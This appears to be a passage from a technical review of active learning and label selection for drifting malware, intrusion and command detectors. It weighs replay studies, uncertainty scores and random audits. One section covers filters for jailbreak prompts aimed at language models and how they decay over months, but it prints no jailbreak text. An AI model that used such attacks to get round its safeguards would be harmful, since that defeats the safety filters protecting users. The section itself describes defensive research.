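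The results are similar at the lower budgets of 50, 100 and 200 labels. DRMD always has the highest F1, and DeepDrebin, with or without Transcendent, always has the lowest excess area. Herzog and colleagues report that a later run with the same settings exactly reproduced the figures for HCC but not those for DRMD, DeepDrebin and four others, because nobody had kept the original version of the training code. Small differences, such as DRMD's 0.3-point lead over DeepDrebin in errors found, therefore mean little.

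### The same predictions with two scores

HCC's two rows share the same classifier, predictions and training labels and differ only in the score, which makes this the cleanest comparison in the study. Replacing softmax confidence with the pseudo loss lowers the share of errors among the 400 least certain apps from 27.4% to 17.2%, but raises F1 after rejection from 25.8% to 43.2%.

An imaginary month shows how both can happen. Of 1,000 apps, 100 are malware. The classifier catches 30 of these, misses 70 and raises 24 false alarms, so it makes 94 errors and has an F1 of 0.39. Each score then rejects 100 apps:

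| | Softmax | Pseudo loss |
|---|---|---|
| Caught malware rejected | 20 | 2 |
| False alarms rejected | 12 | 2 |
| Missed malware rejected | 14 | 14 |
| Correctly classified goodware rejected | 54 | 82 |
| Share of all errors rejected | 28% | 17% |
| F1 on the remaining apps | 0.23 | 0.42 |

Softmax finds more errors, but it also rejects two thirds of the malware that the classifier had caught. The pseudo loss mostly rejects harmless apps, which doesn't lower F1. Herzog and colleagues explain the effect this way, but they don't report how many apps of each kind the two scores rejected.

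The pseudo loss also rejected more apps, 16.2% of arrivals against 10.2%, so the comparison of F1 after rejection isn't quite fair. The extra rejections probably don't explain the whole difference. When Herzog and colleagues rejected exactly the 400 least certain apps each month, F1 after rejection fell by only 1.8 points on average across all sixteen scores, and the ranking of the scores hardly changed.

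F1 after rejection ignores what happens to the rejected apps. If analysts check all 100 rejected apps in the imaginary month and make no mistakes, 68 errors remain with softmax and 78 with the pseudo loss. F1 including the analysts' verdicts is 0.56 with softmax and 0.53 with the pseudo loss, so softmax is the better score even though its F1 after rejection is much lower. A company should use F1 after rejection only if it cares about the apps that nobody checks, for instance because the rejected ones stay in quarantine for weeks.

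This result doesn't test the pseudo loss as Chen, Ding and Wagner designed it, because their classifier learned from malware family names and the version on Hypercube did not. HCC did train with families in the replays on older datasets. With 400 labels a month, the pseudo loss found about the same share of errors as softmax on AndroZoo (71.8% against 72.0%) and the Transcendent dataset (44.5% against 42.8%), and a larger share on APIGraph (53.4% against 44.7%). Both the data and the training differ between these replays and Hypercube, so it's unclear which made the pseudo loss so much worse on Hypercube.

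Nine of the sixteen scores lowered F1 when used to reject apps. All four versions of Transcendent raised it, by 6.0 to 7.0 points. A likely reason is that Transcendent compares each app with earlier examples of its predicted class, so a malware prediction doesn't look doubtful merely because the classifier is generally less sure about malware.

### Falling performance and shifting workload

Every method lost F1 over the 30 months, at rates ranging from 0.81 points a month for CADE to 1.61 for SecSVM, a linear classifier that limits the size of its weights. F1 trended downward in all 80 runs. At one point a month, a classifier that starts with an F1 of 55% ends up near 26%, despite receiving almost 12,000 new labels.

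The older datasets look very different. These are DeepDrebin's results with 400 labels a month:

| Dataset | F1 | F1 change per month | Errors among the 400 least certain | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypercube | 38.5% | −1.23 points | 30.3% | 11.7% |
| AndroZoo | 69.7% | +1.87 points | 64.0% | 37.0% |
| APIGraph | 92.8% | +0.08 points | 70.6% | 11.8% |
| Transcendent | 89.9% | 0.00 points | 60.5% | 15.4% |

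DeepDrebin found the second-highest share of errors on AndroZoo, but mainly because 400 apps are more than a third of a typical month's apps there. Its ranking found six times as many errors as random choice on APIGraph, its best result, and 1.7 times as many on AndroZoo, its worst. Any report of this measure should include the share found by random choice.

Herzog and colleagues describe the steady decline as specific to Hypercube. Every classifier declines, so the data are a more likely cause than any one classifier's design. Android malware may have become harder to recognise, but the labels may also have changed. Much of Hypercube's malware from 2024 may consist of apps that few scanners recognised, which would lower F1 even if attackers had changed nothing. More than half of the runs reached their lowest F1 in October or November 2024, which fits this explanation but does not prove it.

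The rankings also got worse, with failure AUROC falling for 13 of the 16 scores. The AUROC of HCC's pseudo loss fell from 0.62 in the first six months to 0.48 in the last six, slightly worse than chance, while that of softmax confidence on the same predictions stayed at about 0.65.

A classifier's confidence ranking can also get worse while its F1 rises. On AndroZoo with 50 labels a month, DeepDrebin gained 1.81 points of F1 a month, but its failure AUROC fell from 0.76 to 0.46. Uncertainty sampling may have contributed to the drop, since it corrects the easily found errors near the decision boundary and leaves the confident ones. With 400 labels a month, the failure AUROC fell only from 0.78 to 0.75.

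The monthly workload varies even though the threshold changes every month. Thirteen scores rejected fewer apps than the quota on average, and three rejected more. CADE with softmax confidence rejected twice as many as planned, partly because many of its apps had the same score and so fell on the same side of the threshold. In a run with 50 labels a month but a rejection quota of 400, it rejected between 33 and 2,216 apps a month. At 80 checks a day, the smallest month would take about half a day and the largest about 28 days.

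Keeping one threshold for the whole test would be worse for most methods. The number of apps in Hypercube falls from 5,600 to 1,700 a month, so a threshold that rejects a constant share sends analysts fewer apps over time. Scores also drift. With a threshold fixed in mid-2022, HCC's pseudo loss rejected 1,159 apps a month, 38% of the total, and gained 14.6 points of F1. With monthly adjustment, it rejected 570 a month and gained 4.1 points. F1 after rejection therefore can't be compared fairly without the number of rejected apps.

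### Finding errors is different from improving the next classifier

All these measures test how well a score finds the current classifier's errors, which is exactly what rejection needs. Herzog and colleagues also argue that a poor ranking wastes the labelling budget in active learning, but this doesn't follow. As explained earlier, labelling a misclassified app may not improve the next classifier, while labelling a correctly classified one may.

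Suppose a classifier mislabels 60 apps in one month. Forty are near-copies of one malicious app, and the other 20 each belong to a different family. One strategy uses its 40 labels on the near-copies and finds 67% of the errors. Another uses 10 labels on the other 20 errors and 30 on correctly classified apps, so it finds only 17%. If every family returns next month, the first strategy will have prepared the classifier for one family and the second for ten.

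Herzog and colleagues reprint the reviews of an earlier version of the paper. One reviewer made the same objection and asked for a comparison with random selection. The revised paper states that its measures evaluate rejection, not the value of the labels. However, its abstract still says that unreliable confidence misdirects labelling budgets, and the paper still lacks the comparison.

Whatever its results, the study can't show which query strategy a company should use, because it compares detectors and scores. Most of the classifiers selected apps to label by their own uncertainty, so the rows of the main table differ in classifier, training and score, but hardly in query strategy. The two HCC scores shared one set of labeled apps, which had been selected by softmax confidence. Nobody trained a classifier on the apps that the pseudo loss would have selected on Hypercube.

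Comparing Drebin with Transcendent on Drebin comes closest to a test of strategies. Drebin labelled the apps closest to its decision boundary, while Transcendent labelled those with the lowest credibility. Transcendent's 400 labels a month covered 27.2% of its errors, compared with 29.7% for Drebin, but its F1 was higher, at 32.2% against 30.4%. Part of the gain may come from Transcendent's vote of five models, but the version that used only one of these models, trained on four fifths of the labels, also reached 31.5%. Differences of one or two points between runs with different training code are weak evidence, but they don't support the idea that finding more errors produces a better classifier.

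Herzog and colleagues could test the idea with the crossed design described earlier, recording the share of errors found each month and the classifier's F1 in the following months. If the two rise and fall together when the classifier stays the same, the error ranking would be useful for choosing a strategy.

### How much was already known

Another reviewer objected that AURORA mainly confirms older results about uncertainty, and the objection has considerable merit. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) tested image classifiers on pictures with 16 types of distortion, each at five strengths. As the distortion grew, both accuracy and the quality of the probabilities got worse. Temperature scaling worked well on ordinary test pictures, but its errors increased a lot on strongly distorted ones. Combining several independently trained networks held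 up best.

Jaeger and colleagues compared many confidence scores on image data under several kinds of shift, and plain softmax confidence performed best overall. They also criticised the habit of testing a score on whether it recognises unfamiliar samples when its purpose is to find errors. CADE's original test on hidden malware families is open to this criticism.

Li, Qiu and colleagues (2021) had already partly tested whether confidence scores find errors in Android malware detection, in *Can We Leverage Predictive Uncertainty to Detect Dataset Shift and Adversarial Examples*. They combined four neural networks with six ways of estimating uncertainty, trained the resulting 24 detectors on apps from 2014, and tested them on apps from each month of 2015 and 2016. Most detectors remained confident about most apps while their performance fell, and Li and colleagues concluded that none of the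 methods coped well with change over time.

Herzog and colleagues reply that earlier work used fixed test sets, not months of drift with monthly retraining. This is only partly right, because Li and colleagues did test month by month, but they never updated their detectors. AURORA adds evidence that regular retraining on hundreds of new labels doesn't keep the ranking reliable. The older studies also give little reason to expect DeepDrebin's result on AndroZoo, where F1 rose while the ranking fell below chance, or the reversal between HCC's two scores after rejection. However, all of this evidence comes from Android apps described by Drebin's features, and Herzog and colleagues list other kinds of data as an open question.

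## Evidence from Windows malware, network intrusion and other security tasks

Most of the results so far come from Android, where about one app in ten is malicious and a classifier can lose almost a quarter of its F1 in six months. Windows classifiers often decay more slowly, and malware makes up nearly half of some Windows datasets. Attacks are rare in network traffic. Therefore, a query strategy that works well on Android may add little elsewhere.

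### Slower drift in Windows and PDF files

Kan and colleagues repeated their date-ordered tests on Windows programs and PDF files. The Windows data, from EMBER, had 255,499 benign and 148,231 malicious programs from 2017 and 2018. Boosted trees trained on the first three months had an AUT of 0.80 over the next 21 months, whereas Drebin's AUT on Android was 0.61 over 24 months. The PDF data came from Hidost, a tool that extracts document structure, and had 1,465,737 benign and 102,234 malicious files from 14 weeks of 2012. A random forest trained on the first four weeks had an AUT of 0.97 over the other ten.

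Kan and colleagues conclude that Windows and PDF malware drift much less than Android malware, probably because Windows has a slower development cycle and the PDF format is stable. This is plausible, but the comparison is weak. The Windows malware had at least 40 detections and the Android malware at least four, and a high threshold can make a classifier seem to age more slowly. Malware also makes up 37% of this EMBER data, compared with 10% of the Android data, and a higher share raises F1 by itself. The PDF data cover only ten weeks, which Kan and colleagues acknowledge may be too short to show drift.

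The drift in the Windows data is partly artificial. F1 fell after January 2018, but EMBER's creators had deliberately put more elusive malware into the 2018 release.

Tuning the no-update baseline helped outside Android too. On EMBER, raising the share of malware in the training set from 25% to 50% increased the AUT from 0.80 to 0.83, and on Hidost, raising it from 4% to 10% increased the AUT from 0.97 to 0.98. Kan and colleagues left both datasets out of their active learning experiments because the data drifted less.

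### Random selection does well on BODMAS

BODMAS, one of the datasets used to test SEED, comes with its own comparison of query strategies. In *BODMAS*, Yang, Ciptadi and colleagues started with boosted trees trained on EMBER and tested them on each month from October 2019 to September 2020. Each month from November on, they labelled 1% of the previous month's programs (62 to 124 labels), added them to the training set, retrained and tested on the new month. The experiment therefore kept the correct time order, although it assumed that all labels were ready when the month ended.

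Three strategies selected programs at random, by low prediction probability (uncertainty sampling), or by high non-conformity, each with five random seeds. Without updates, monthly F1 ranged from 92.1% to 97.8%. With any of the three strategies, it stayed above 97%, and non-conformity was only slightly better than random selection.

This is weak evidence against active selection, because an F1 of 97% leaves a better strategy at most three points to gain. Random selection also had an easy task because about 47% of the programs in the test months were malicious. Fifty random labels would include about 23 malicious programs, compared with five on Android. The strategies differed much more in Minnei and colleagues' EMBER experiment, which began with a single month of labels.

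The gain is surprising because only about 1,000 new labels were added over the year to a training set of more than a million programs. Saul and colleagues repeated the random version with a much smaller starting set of 11,313 programs from BODMAS itself. About 66 new labels a month raised average recall from 93.6% to 95.8% and lowered the FPR from 0.10% to 0.08%.

They also broke down the errors of the classifier that was never updated. In August 2020, it missed 18.5% of malware from families absent from its training data and 14.4% of malware from known families. But new families made up only 9% of that month's malware, so about nine in ten missed programs came from known families. In July, the classifier missed a larger share of malware from known families than from new ones. A query strategy that selects only malware from new families would have left out most of these errors, while random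 selection samples both kinds.

Saul and colleagues' own system, Trident, had an average F1 of 0.982 without any new labels, slightly above the 0.978 for monthly retraining. Trident combines the original classifier with detection rules that a language model wrote from one month of sandbox reports, which record what a program does when it runs in isolation. The language model also gives its own verdict when the other two disagree. However, the retrained classifier had no sandbox reports, so the two systems differed in features as well as labels. Retraining Trident's classifier with the same 66 labels a month would show whether active learning still adds anything.

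### Adapting to drifted malware with few samples

In *Revisiting Concept Drift in Windows Malware Detection*, Li, Iyengar and colleagues (2024) compared ways of learning from new labels, not ways of choosing which samples to label. They picked samples at random in their main malware detection experiments and used the earliest new samples of each family in a separate test on telling malware families apart. (Li, Qiu and colleagues, who studied uncertainty on Android, are a different team.) Their method converts a program into a graph of the paths its instructions can take, and a neural network turns the graph into an embedding. One part of the system is trained to separate malware from goodware. Another is trained to tell old programs from new ones, while the embedding network is trained to make them indistinguishable. The classifier then has to rely on features that old and new programs share.

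The first experiment used an older benchmark without dates and hid one malware family at a time. With 20 labelled samples from the new data, average accuracy was over 98%. Two later tests used malware collected from March to September 2024, excluding June. In the first, the classifier trained on samples from March to May plus 20 to 500 labelled samples from July, then classified the August samples. In the second, the labelled samples came from August and the classifier was tested on samples from September.

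Accuracy was much lower on the dated malware. With 200 new labels, the method roughly matched ordinary classifiers that were trained on three quarters of the test month's own data and reached 77% and 79%. Labelling every program as benign would have given about 55%. Li and colleagues describe the method's result as a fivefold saving in labels, but continuing to train an older model on 500 new labels gave the same accuracy, so the saving over that approach is 2.5-fold.

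The experiment tested only the malware in chronological order. The benign programs came from clean Windows installations, had no dates and were divided among the months at random. The experiment therefore has no drift in benign software and can't show how many false alarms new legitimate programs would cause.

Li and colleagues' cold start also differs from Chen, Ding and Wagner's, because it trains on the new labels alone instead of keeping the old ones. On the older benchmark, a neural network given 20 new labels reached 91.0% with a warm start and 75.9% with a cold start. Much of this 15-point gap may therefore come from discarding the old training data.

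Li and colleagues expect better query strategies to improve their results further, but random selection did well on BODMAS, so this needs testing. One of their experiments suggests that the choice of samples can matter. They disguised all the September malware with an encryption tool, and adding 20 August samples disguised in the same way to 100 ordinary ones raised accuracy by 11%. A strategy that picked out the first disguised programs could have a similar effect.

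### Suspicious commands and a real analyst

Attackers can avoid using malicious files by misusing programs already on a computer. For example, the Windows tool certutil manages security certificates but can also download files. *Living-Off-The-Land Command Detection Using Active Learning* (Ongun, Tian and colleagues, 2021) presents LOLAL, a system for detecting commands that misuse programs in this way, using data from a Microsoft security product.

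LOLAL sorts commands into a benign class and five malicious classes, one for each misused tool. It then alternates between two ways of choosing samples. One is margin sampling. The other takes the command that is least typical of its predicted class $c$, according to the anomaly score

$$A(x) = -\sum_j \log P(x_j \mid c)$$

where $x_j$ are the command's features. LOLAL makes both choices separately for each class, so a common type of attack can't use up the whole budget.

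In the main experiment, LOLAL began with ten random labels from a set of 1,987 commands and added five per round. After 30 rounds it had 160 labels, and recall was at least 97% in all five malicious classes. Precision was also at least 97% in four of them, and 88% in the fifth. The advantage over other strategies was less clear:

| Strategy | F1 with 60 labels | F1 with 85 labels | F1 with 110 labels |
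|---|---|---|---|
| LOLAL | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Uncertain commands only | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| Anomalous commands only | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| Random | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.87 |

Neither signal alone was consistently better than random selection. The two together were better throughout, but these results are averages of five runs, and the standard deviation for random selection was between 0.08 and 0.20.

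The test was not chronological. The starting commands were random picks, and all the others were available from the first round, so the result shows how quickly LOLAL learns a fixed collection of commands, not whether it can keep up with new attacks. The collection was also unusual, because detection rules had already flagged every command in it and 77% were malicious. Two of the strongest signs of malice were "aptsimulator" and "attackiq", which came from security teams' simulated attacks and are unlikely to appear in real attackers' commands.

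Ongun and colleagues also ran a trial with a security analyst, which is rare in this field. The classifier trained on all 1,987 commands, then selected 50 a round from a larger pool for the analyst to label. The analyst agreed with the classifier on 58% of the selected commands in the first round, 63% in the second and 73% in the third. Agreement may have risen because the classifier improved or because the hardest commands came first. Checking the classifier on a separate test set, or on some randomly chosen commands in each round, would have distinguished between these explanations.

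Their work also hints that uncertain samples may be hard for people. The classifier did worst on misuse of msbuild, a tool for building software, and human experts sometimes couldn't tell from those commands whether the intent was malicious. Only 33 of the labelled commands belonged to this class, so a shortage of examples may also explain the classifier's difficulty.

### Network traffic and constructed drift

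Network intrusion detectors look for attacks in records of traffic. *Generative Active Adaptation for Drifting and Imbalanced Network Intrusion Detection* (2025) argues that earlier active learning methods for this task looked for uncertain or rare attacks without dealing with drift, and that classifiers often misclassify rare attacks with high confidence. Uncertainty sampling misses these attacks, just as it misses new Android malware families that are misclassified with high confidence. The paper uses two public collections, CIC 2017 and CIC 2018, which contain different variants of some attacks. Moving from one collection to the other simulates a sudden change, but it can't show how a monthly labelling budget would perform as traffic changes gradually.

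A related experiment shows how much constructed drift can mislead. Fernández-Barrios, Pastor-López and colleagues (2026), in *Candidate Comparability Before Promotion*, studied when a retrained detector should replace the old one. For an old detector $h$ and a new one $h'$, they define the value of replacement as

$$V = \sum_{k=1}^{H} w_k\left[\mathrm{BA}(h', W_{t+k}) - \mathrm{BA}(h, W_{t+k})\right]$$

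where BA is balanced accuracy, $W_{t+k}$ is a future window of traffic, and the weights $w_k$ add up to one. If the new detector gains two points in one window and loses four in the next, and both count equally, replacement costs one point on average.

In some tests on three public benchmarks with constructed drift, always installing the new detector was worse than never updating. This was due to the experimental setup, in which the new detector had to use feature scaling fitted to the old traffic and trained on 512 samples per class, about a quarter as many as the old one. When the new detector had its own scaling and 2,000 samples per class, the average harm disappeared. Always updating also caused no net harm in thirteen replays of real traffic in date order.

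The experiment is relevant to comparing query strategies, although it doesn't compare any itself. A strategy can look harmful because the retrained classifier has too few samples, as some strategies did on Android with a 1% budget. The balanced training sets also leave out the hardest part of the job, which is finding enough attacks. If one connection in 1,000 is an attack, finding 2,000 attacks by random labelling would take about two million labels.

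### Filters for jailbreak prompts

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a language model to answer a request it should refuse. In *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025), a detector trained on one month of prompts missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later. Piet and colleagues also tested two versions of weekly retraining, one with correct labels for all earlier prompts and the other with the detector's own predictions after the first month. Both caught 99.7% of jailbreaks at an FPR of 0.1%, compared with 95.8% without updates. They did not test retraining with labels for only a selected subset of prompts, as in active learning.

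Pseudo-labels thus did as well as full labelling, unlike on Android, so a query strategy could not have improved the results. The way the dataset was built probably explains much of this. About 3,000 of its 3,900 jailbreaks combine 76 known jailbreak texts with different harmful requests, so the same texts appear again and again. Piet and colleagues expect self-training to fail if a completely new technique appears suddenly.

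### Four differences between the tasks

The tasks differ in how fast the data change, how common attacks are, how long a reliable label takes and what a false alarm costs:

| Task | Measured decay | Attacks in the data | Reliable label | False alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Android apps | F1 from 0.99 to 0.76 in six months | About 10% | Scanners may need weeks, analysts hours or days | Legitimate app flagged |
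| Windows programs | F1 from 0.975 to 0.91 in a year | 37% in EMBER, 43% in BODMAS | As for Android | Legitimate program blocked |
| PDF files | Little in ten weeks | 6.5% in Hidost | Scanner verdicts, delay not measured | Legitimate document blocked |
| System commands | Not measured | 77%, after filtering by rules | Analyst's judgement, time not reported | Unnecessary warning |
| Network traffic | Depends on the network | Usually very few | Requires an investigation | Wasted work or blocked traffic |
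| Jailbreak prompts | Missed attacks from 0.2% to 5.5% in nine months | 17% | Depends on the safety policy | Harmless request refused |

The share of attacks most clearly affects query strategies. If one network connection in 10,000 is an attack, 50 connections chosen at random for labeling have a 0.5% chance of including any attacks. Random selection's success on BODMAS is therefore almost no evidence of how well it would work in intrusion detection, where a strategy has to find attacks before it can choose among them.

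Waiting longer for a label helps only if there is a settled answer. Antivirus scanners' verdicts on a file usually converge, but *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) points out that language-model safety has no agreed formal definition. Two companies may correctly give the same prompt different labels, and a policy change can make old labels wrong even if the prompts stay the same. The monthly loop may also be too slow for safety filters. Ming (2026), in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, describes a filter in commercial use that adapts to a new threat in 16 to 24 hours, with about two hours of human work. It learns from synthetic examples of the failures it finds, so it isn't a test of label selection either.

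The harm from a false alarm depends on what the alarm triggers. Ziai (2019), in *Active Learning for Network Intrusion Detection*, notes that false alarms waste investigators' time or block legitimate traffic. At an FPR of 0.1%, a million legitimate connections a day would produce 1,000 false alarms, which would take more than 12 days to check at 80 a day. The Microsoft product behind LOLAL can tolerate a higher rate because it warns customers about suspicious commands without blocking them.

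## What a replay of old data cannot show

Every replay assumes that the same samples would have arrived whatever the classifier did, that analysts label samples correctly, and that each sample has a label for scoring. A company that deploys a classifier can't count on any of these. F1 and the other usual measures need true labels, which Herzog and colleagues point out are missing after deployment.

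### Attackers who respond

The drift in old data includes attackers' reactions, but only to the detectors of the time. When Chen, Ding and Wagner's method learned to recognise the malware family Mecor in the replay, the recorded samples kept arriving as before, because nobody had used that method in 2014. If the method had been in use, a developer whose program was blocked might have altered it or given up, and the method's real benefit would then have been smaller or larger than in the replay.

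Such errors don't cancel out when comparing query strategies, because the strategy that catches more malware gives attackers more reason to change it. Suppose 30 apps from a new malware family appear each month for six months. In a replay, strategy A gets the family labelled in the first month and catches the remaining 150 apps, while strategy B never finds it. But if the developer rewrites the program after each month in which it is caught, and A needs a month to learn each new version, A catches only 90. B still catches none, since the developer has no reason to change the program.

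In *REPLICANT*, McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues (2026) argue that Android malware drifts partly because attackers try to avoid detection. They added a simulated attacker that alters malware to make a detector classify it as goodware to a replay of old data. Over three years of test data, labelling 400 apps a month, chosen by uncertainty, raised the average F1 on unaltered apps from 26.7% to 49.8%, but the attacker succeeded almost as often as before. Active learning even reduced the resistance of detectors already trained against the attacker. Retraining on both newly labelled apps and altered malware preserved most of that resistance, with an F1 of 49.0%.

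This simulated attacker learned its behaviour against the original detectors and then stayed the same, so the experiment doesn't test what happens when both sides adapt. A real attacker could do better by adjusting to each update, or worse for lack of time and skill. Still, the result shows that a higher F1 in an ordinary replay is poor evidence that a detector resists deliberate evasion.

Attackers can also adapt to how apps are selected for analysts to label. Chen, Ding and Wagner warn about apps designed to attract labels, but a replay can't test this because the developers of the old apps had never heard of the query strategy. Random selection is harder to influence. Someone who supplies 1% of the apps gets about 1% of the labels under random selection, but could get a much larger share when the top-ranked apps are labeled.

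### Reviewers and scoring labels

When Miller and colleagues simulated reviewers who recognised 80% of malware and wrongly flagged 5% of goodware, recall at a 1% false positive rate fell by only 5%. But the simulation drew each error at random. An analyst who doesn't recognise a new family will probably mislabel every sample of it, and the classifier then learns a consistent mistake. The mistake would affect the classifier more in Miller and colleagues' system, because it gives a reviewer's goodware label ten times the usual weight.

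An analyst's verdict can also be right for the case but wrong as a label for the command that triggered it. *Democratizing ML for Enterprise Security* (Momeni, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google system that flags suspicious commands and learns from analysts' verdicts. An analyst may escalate a case for reasons unrelated to the command, or close it because of an unrelated issue.

A company can measure such errors instead of assuming there are none. *Detecting Adversarial Advertisements in the Wild* (Sculley, Otey and colleagues, 2011) describes Google's system for blocking harmful advertisements. Google relied on specially trained raters after cheap crowd workers produced labels that were too poor in pilot tests. Senior experts regularly re-rated a sample of each rater's decisions, and another group of experts checked the senior experts' work.

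The labels used for scoring can also be wrong. Malware that nobody ever recognised counts as goodware in a replay, so flagging it counts as a false alarm. If a classifier flags 80 apps and 60 of them have malware labels, its measured precision is 0.75. If five of the other 20 are unrecognised malware, its true precision is 0.81. Miller and colleagues describe a related circularity in their final labels, which come from the votes of antivirus scanners. A scanner's false alarm makes a malware label more likely, which lowers that scanner's measured false positive rate.

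Old records from a single company can be worse. *Implementing Active Learning in Cybersecurity* (2023) describes a large financial firm where one analyst checked outgoing emails by hand every week for breaches of company policy. According to the study, this process probably produced both misses and false alarms. A replay on those records would count every breach the analyst missed as a harmless email.

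### Why queried samples cannot measure a live system

In the earlier example of a month with 1,000 apps and 60 errors, uncertainty sampling picked 50 apps, and the classifier was wrong about 20 of them. In a replay, labels are available for the whole month, so researchers can calculate the true error rate of 6%. A company with only the 50 labels would calculate 40%. Without further assumptions, the true rate could be anywhere from 2%, if the other 950 predictions are all right, to 97%, if they are all wrong.

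Ongun and colleagues saw the same effect in their trial with a real analyst. The classifier did worse on the commands it had selected than on the existing labelled data. They expected this because it had selected uncertain and unusual commands. In *Active Testing*, Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues (2021) consider the bias from selecting data this way far more harmful in testing than in training.

Tracking the biased figure over time doesn't help much. If next month's 50 queried apps contain only five errors, the classifier may have improved, or its confidence ranking may have stopped picking out the errors. Herzog and colleagues' AndroZoo results show that the ranking can get worse while the classifier improves, since F1 rose as the ranking fell below chance.

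Kottke, Schellinger and colleagues (2019), in *Limitations of Assessing Active Learning Performance at Runtime*, tested five ways to estimate accuracy from the selected labels alone and found none of them reliable. They used simple data with two overlapping groups of points and 10, 30 or 50 labels. Cross-validation greatly underestimated accuracy when the labels came from near the boundary, and mostly overestimated it when they came from far away. Adding up the classifier's own probabilities seemed to work in one case, but only because two errors cancelled.

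### Weighting by the chance of selection

Weighting by the inverse of the selection probability, which *Importance Weighted Active Learning* (2008) used to correct sampling bias in training, can also correct a measured error rate. The selection has to be partly random, and the company has to record each sample's chance of being picked. Let $Q$ be the labelled samples, $\pi_i$ the probability that sample $i$ was among them, and $e_i$ equal to 1 if the prediction was wrong and 0 otherwise. Then

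$$\hat r = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i\in Q}\frac{e_i}{\pi_i}$$

is an unbiased estimate of the error rate over all $N$ samples. The price is extra variance, as *On the reusability of samples in active learning* (2022) notes.

As in training, the correction fails when the queried apps are simply the top of a ranking. Each of the 50 queried apps counts once, and the other 950 don't count because they had no chance of selection. The weighted estimate is 20/1,000, or 2%, however many errors the 950 contain. Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021) prove in *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning* that if a selection method ignores some samples, the estimate falls short by the total loss on those samples divided by $N$. Here the shortfall is 40/1,000, or four percentage points.

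Their own estimator suits a strategy that picks samples one after another. With $M$ labels in all, let $q_m$ be the probability of choosing the sample that was actually chosen at step $m$, and $u_m=1/(N-m+1)$ the probability it would have had in a purely random draw from the remaining samples. The estimate is

$$\hat r=\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}v_m e_m,\qquad v_m=\frac{(M-m)+(N-M)\,u_m/q_m}{N-m}$$

When all remaining samples are equally likely to be picked, every weight $v_m$ is 1 and the estimate is an ordinary average. Under any other selection rule, the estimate stays unbiased as long as every remaining sample has some chance of being picked at each step. Farquhar and colleagues suggest ensuring this by picking at random with a small probability $\varepsilon$ and otherwise taking the top-ranked sample.

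This fix can give an unbiased estimate that still varies too much to be useful. With $\varepsilon=0.1$ and 50 labels from the month of 1,000 apps, about five picks are random. Each random pick gets a weight of nearly 10, while the top-ranked apps get weights of 0.05 or less. In about four months out of five, the random picks include no error from outside the uncertain group, and the estimate is about 1%. In the other months it jumps to 20% or more. The estimate is right on average over many such months, but a company has to act on each month's estimate as it comes.

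Kossen and colleagues get better estimates by choosing samples for measurement. In theory, the best rule draws each sample with a probability proportional to its loss. Since the loss is unknown, they predict it with a second model, preferably of a different kind from the classifier. Using the classifier itself takes less compute, but the predicted loss is then low wherever the classifier is confident, even if it is wrong. An app from a new malware family that the classifier wrongly scores at 0.02 would be one twenty-fourth as likely to be drawn as an app scored at 0.48.

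The weighted estimate and the estimate from a plain random sample are both unbiased, so the weighted one can only be better by having lower variance, as *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (2025) explains. *Prediction-Powered Active Testing* (Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues, 2026) reduces the variance further by using another model's predictions for the unlabeled samples. Roughly, if that model's predictions imply an error rate of 5%, and the weighted labels show that this is one percentage point too low, the combined estimate is 6%. Bad predictions make the estimate noisier but don't bias it. The method needed substantially fewer labels than earlier ones for valid confidence intervals, but it was tested on image and tabular data, without malware or attackers.

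Reweighting was also one of the five methods that failed in Kottke and colleagues' test, probably because their artificial selection hardly ever picked points outside two narrow bands, so 50 labels couldn't represent the rest of the data. They also applied the weights to cross-validation, which trains on only part of the labels.

As in a replay, a company can use the March labels to measure only the classifier that made the March predictions, not the one its engineers train on those labels for April. Farquhar and colleagues found that the weights improved the training of simple models such as linear regression, but could be ineffective or harmful for neural networks. A company can therefore use the weights for measurement and leave them out of training.

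### A random audit

The simplest way to measure a live classifier is to label a random sample of each month's apps. With 100 apps and a true error rate of 6%, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.06\times 0.94}{100}}\approx 0.024$$

or about 2.4 percentage points. In most months the estimate will be somewhere between 1% and 11%, so this audit would notice a rise to 20% but not a rise to 8%. Halving the standard error takes 400 labels.

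The audit can share its labels with active learning. This table compares several ways to estimate the 6%, all unbiased if the company weights the two groups by their size:

| Labels in the month | Standard error |
|---|---|
| 50 at random | 3.4 points |
| 25 from the 50 most uncertain apps, 25 from the other 950 | 3.8 points |
| 6 from the 50 most uncertain apps, 44 from the other 950 | 3.0 points |
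| 100 at random | 2.4 points |
| All 50 most uncertain apps, 100 from the other 950 | 1.9 points |

Splitting 50 labels equally between the uncertain group and the remaining apps is worse than choosing them all at random, because two thirds of the errors are outside the uncertain group. The best split gains only 0.4 points. But a company that already queries the 50 most uncertain apps knows exactly which of them are errors, so it needs the audit only for the rest.

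Recall is much harder to measure than the error rate. In this month the classifier catches 60 of 100 malicious apps. A random audit of 100 apps would include about ten malicious ones, so the standard error of recall would be around 15 points. Combining a year of audits would reduce it to about 4.5 points, but only if recall stayed the same all year, which is unlikely under drift.

At 80 labels a day, labeling 100 apps for an audit takes a day and a quarter, twice as long as labeling a monthly budget of 50 queries. Kottke and colleagues object that extra labels for evaluation defeat the purpose of active learning, and that holding labels back leaves fewer for training. But in a monthly loop, the audited apps can join the training set as soon as they have been used to test the old classifier, because the next month brings a new audit. The company loses only whatever extra improvement the classifier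 would have gained from training on chosen apps instead of random ones.

Chen, Ding and Wagner's replays give a rough idea of how large this difference is. Their method lost 2.3 points of F1 on APIGraph and 0.4 on AndroZoo when its budget fell from 200 labels a month to 100. The loss would probably be smaller if the other 100 labels were used for a random audit and then for training.

### What deployed systems have measured

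*Experiences of Landing Machine Learning onto Market-Scale Mobile Malware Detection* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2020) describes a classifier that has checked about 10,000 apps a day for Tencent's Android app store since March 2018. It is retrained every month on all apps seen so far, with labels from its own predictions and manual inspection. Over the first 12 months, monthly precision was between 98.5% and 99.0% and recall between 96.5% and 97.0%.

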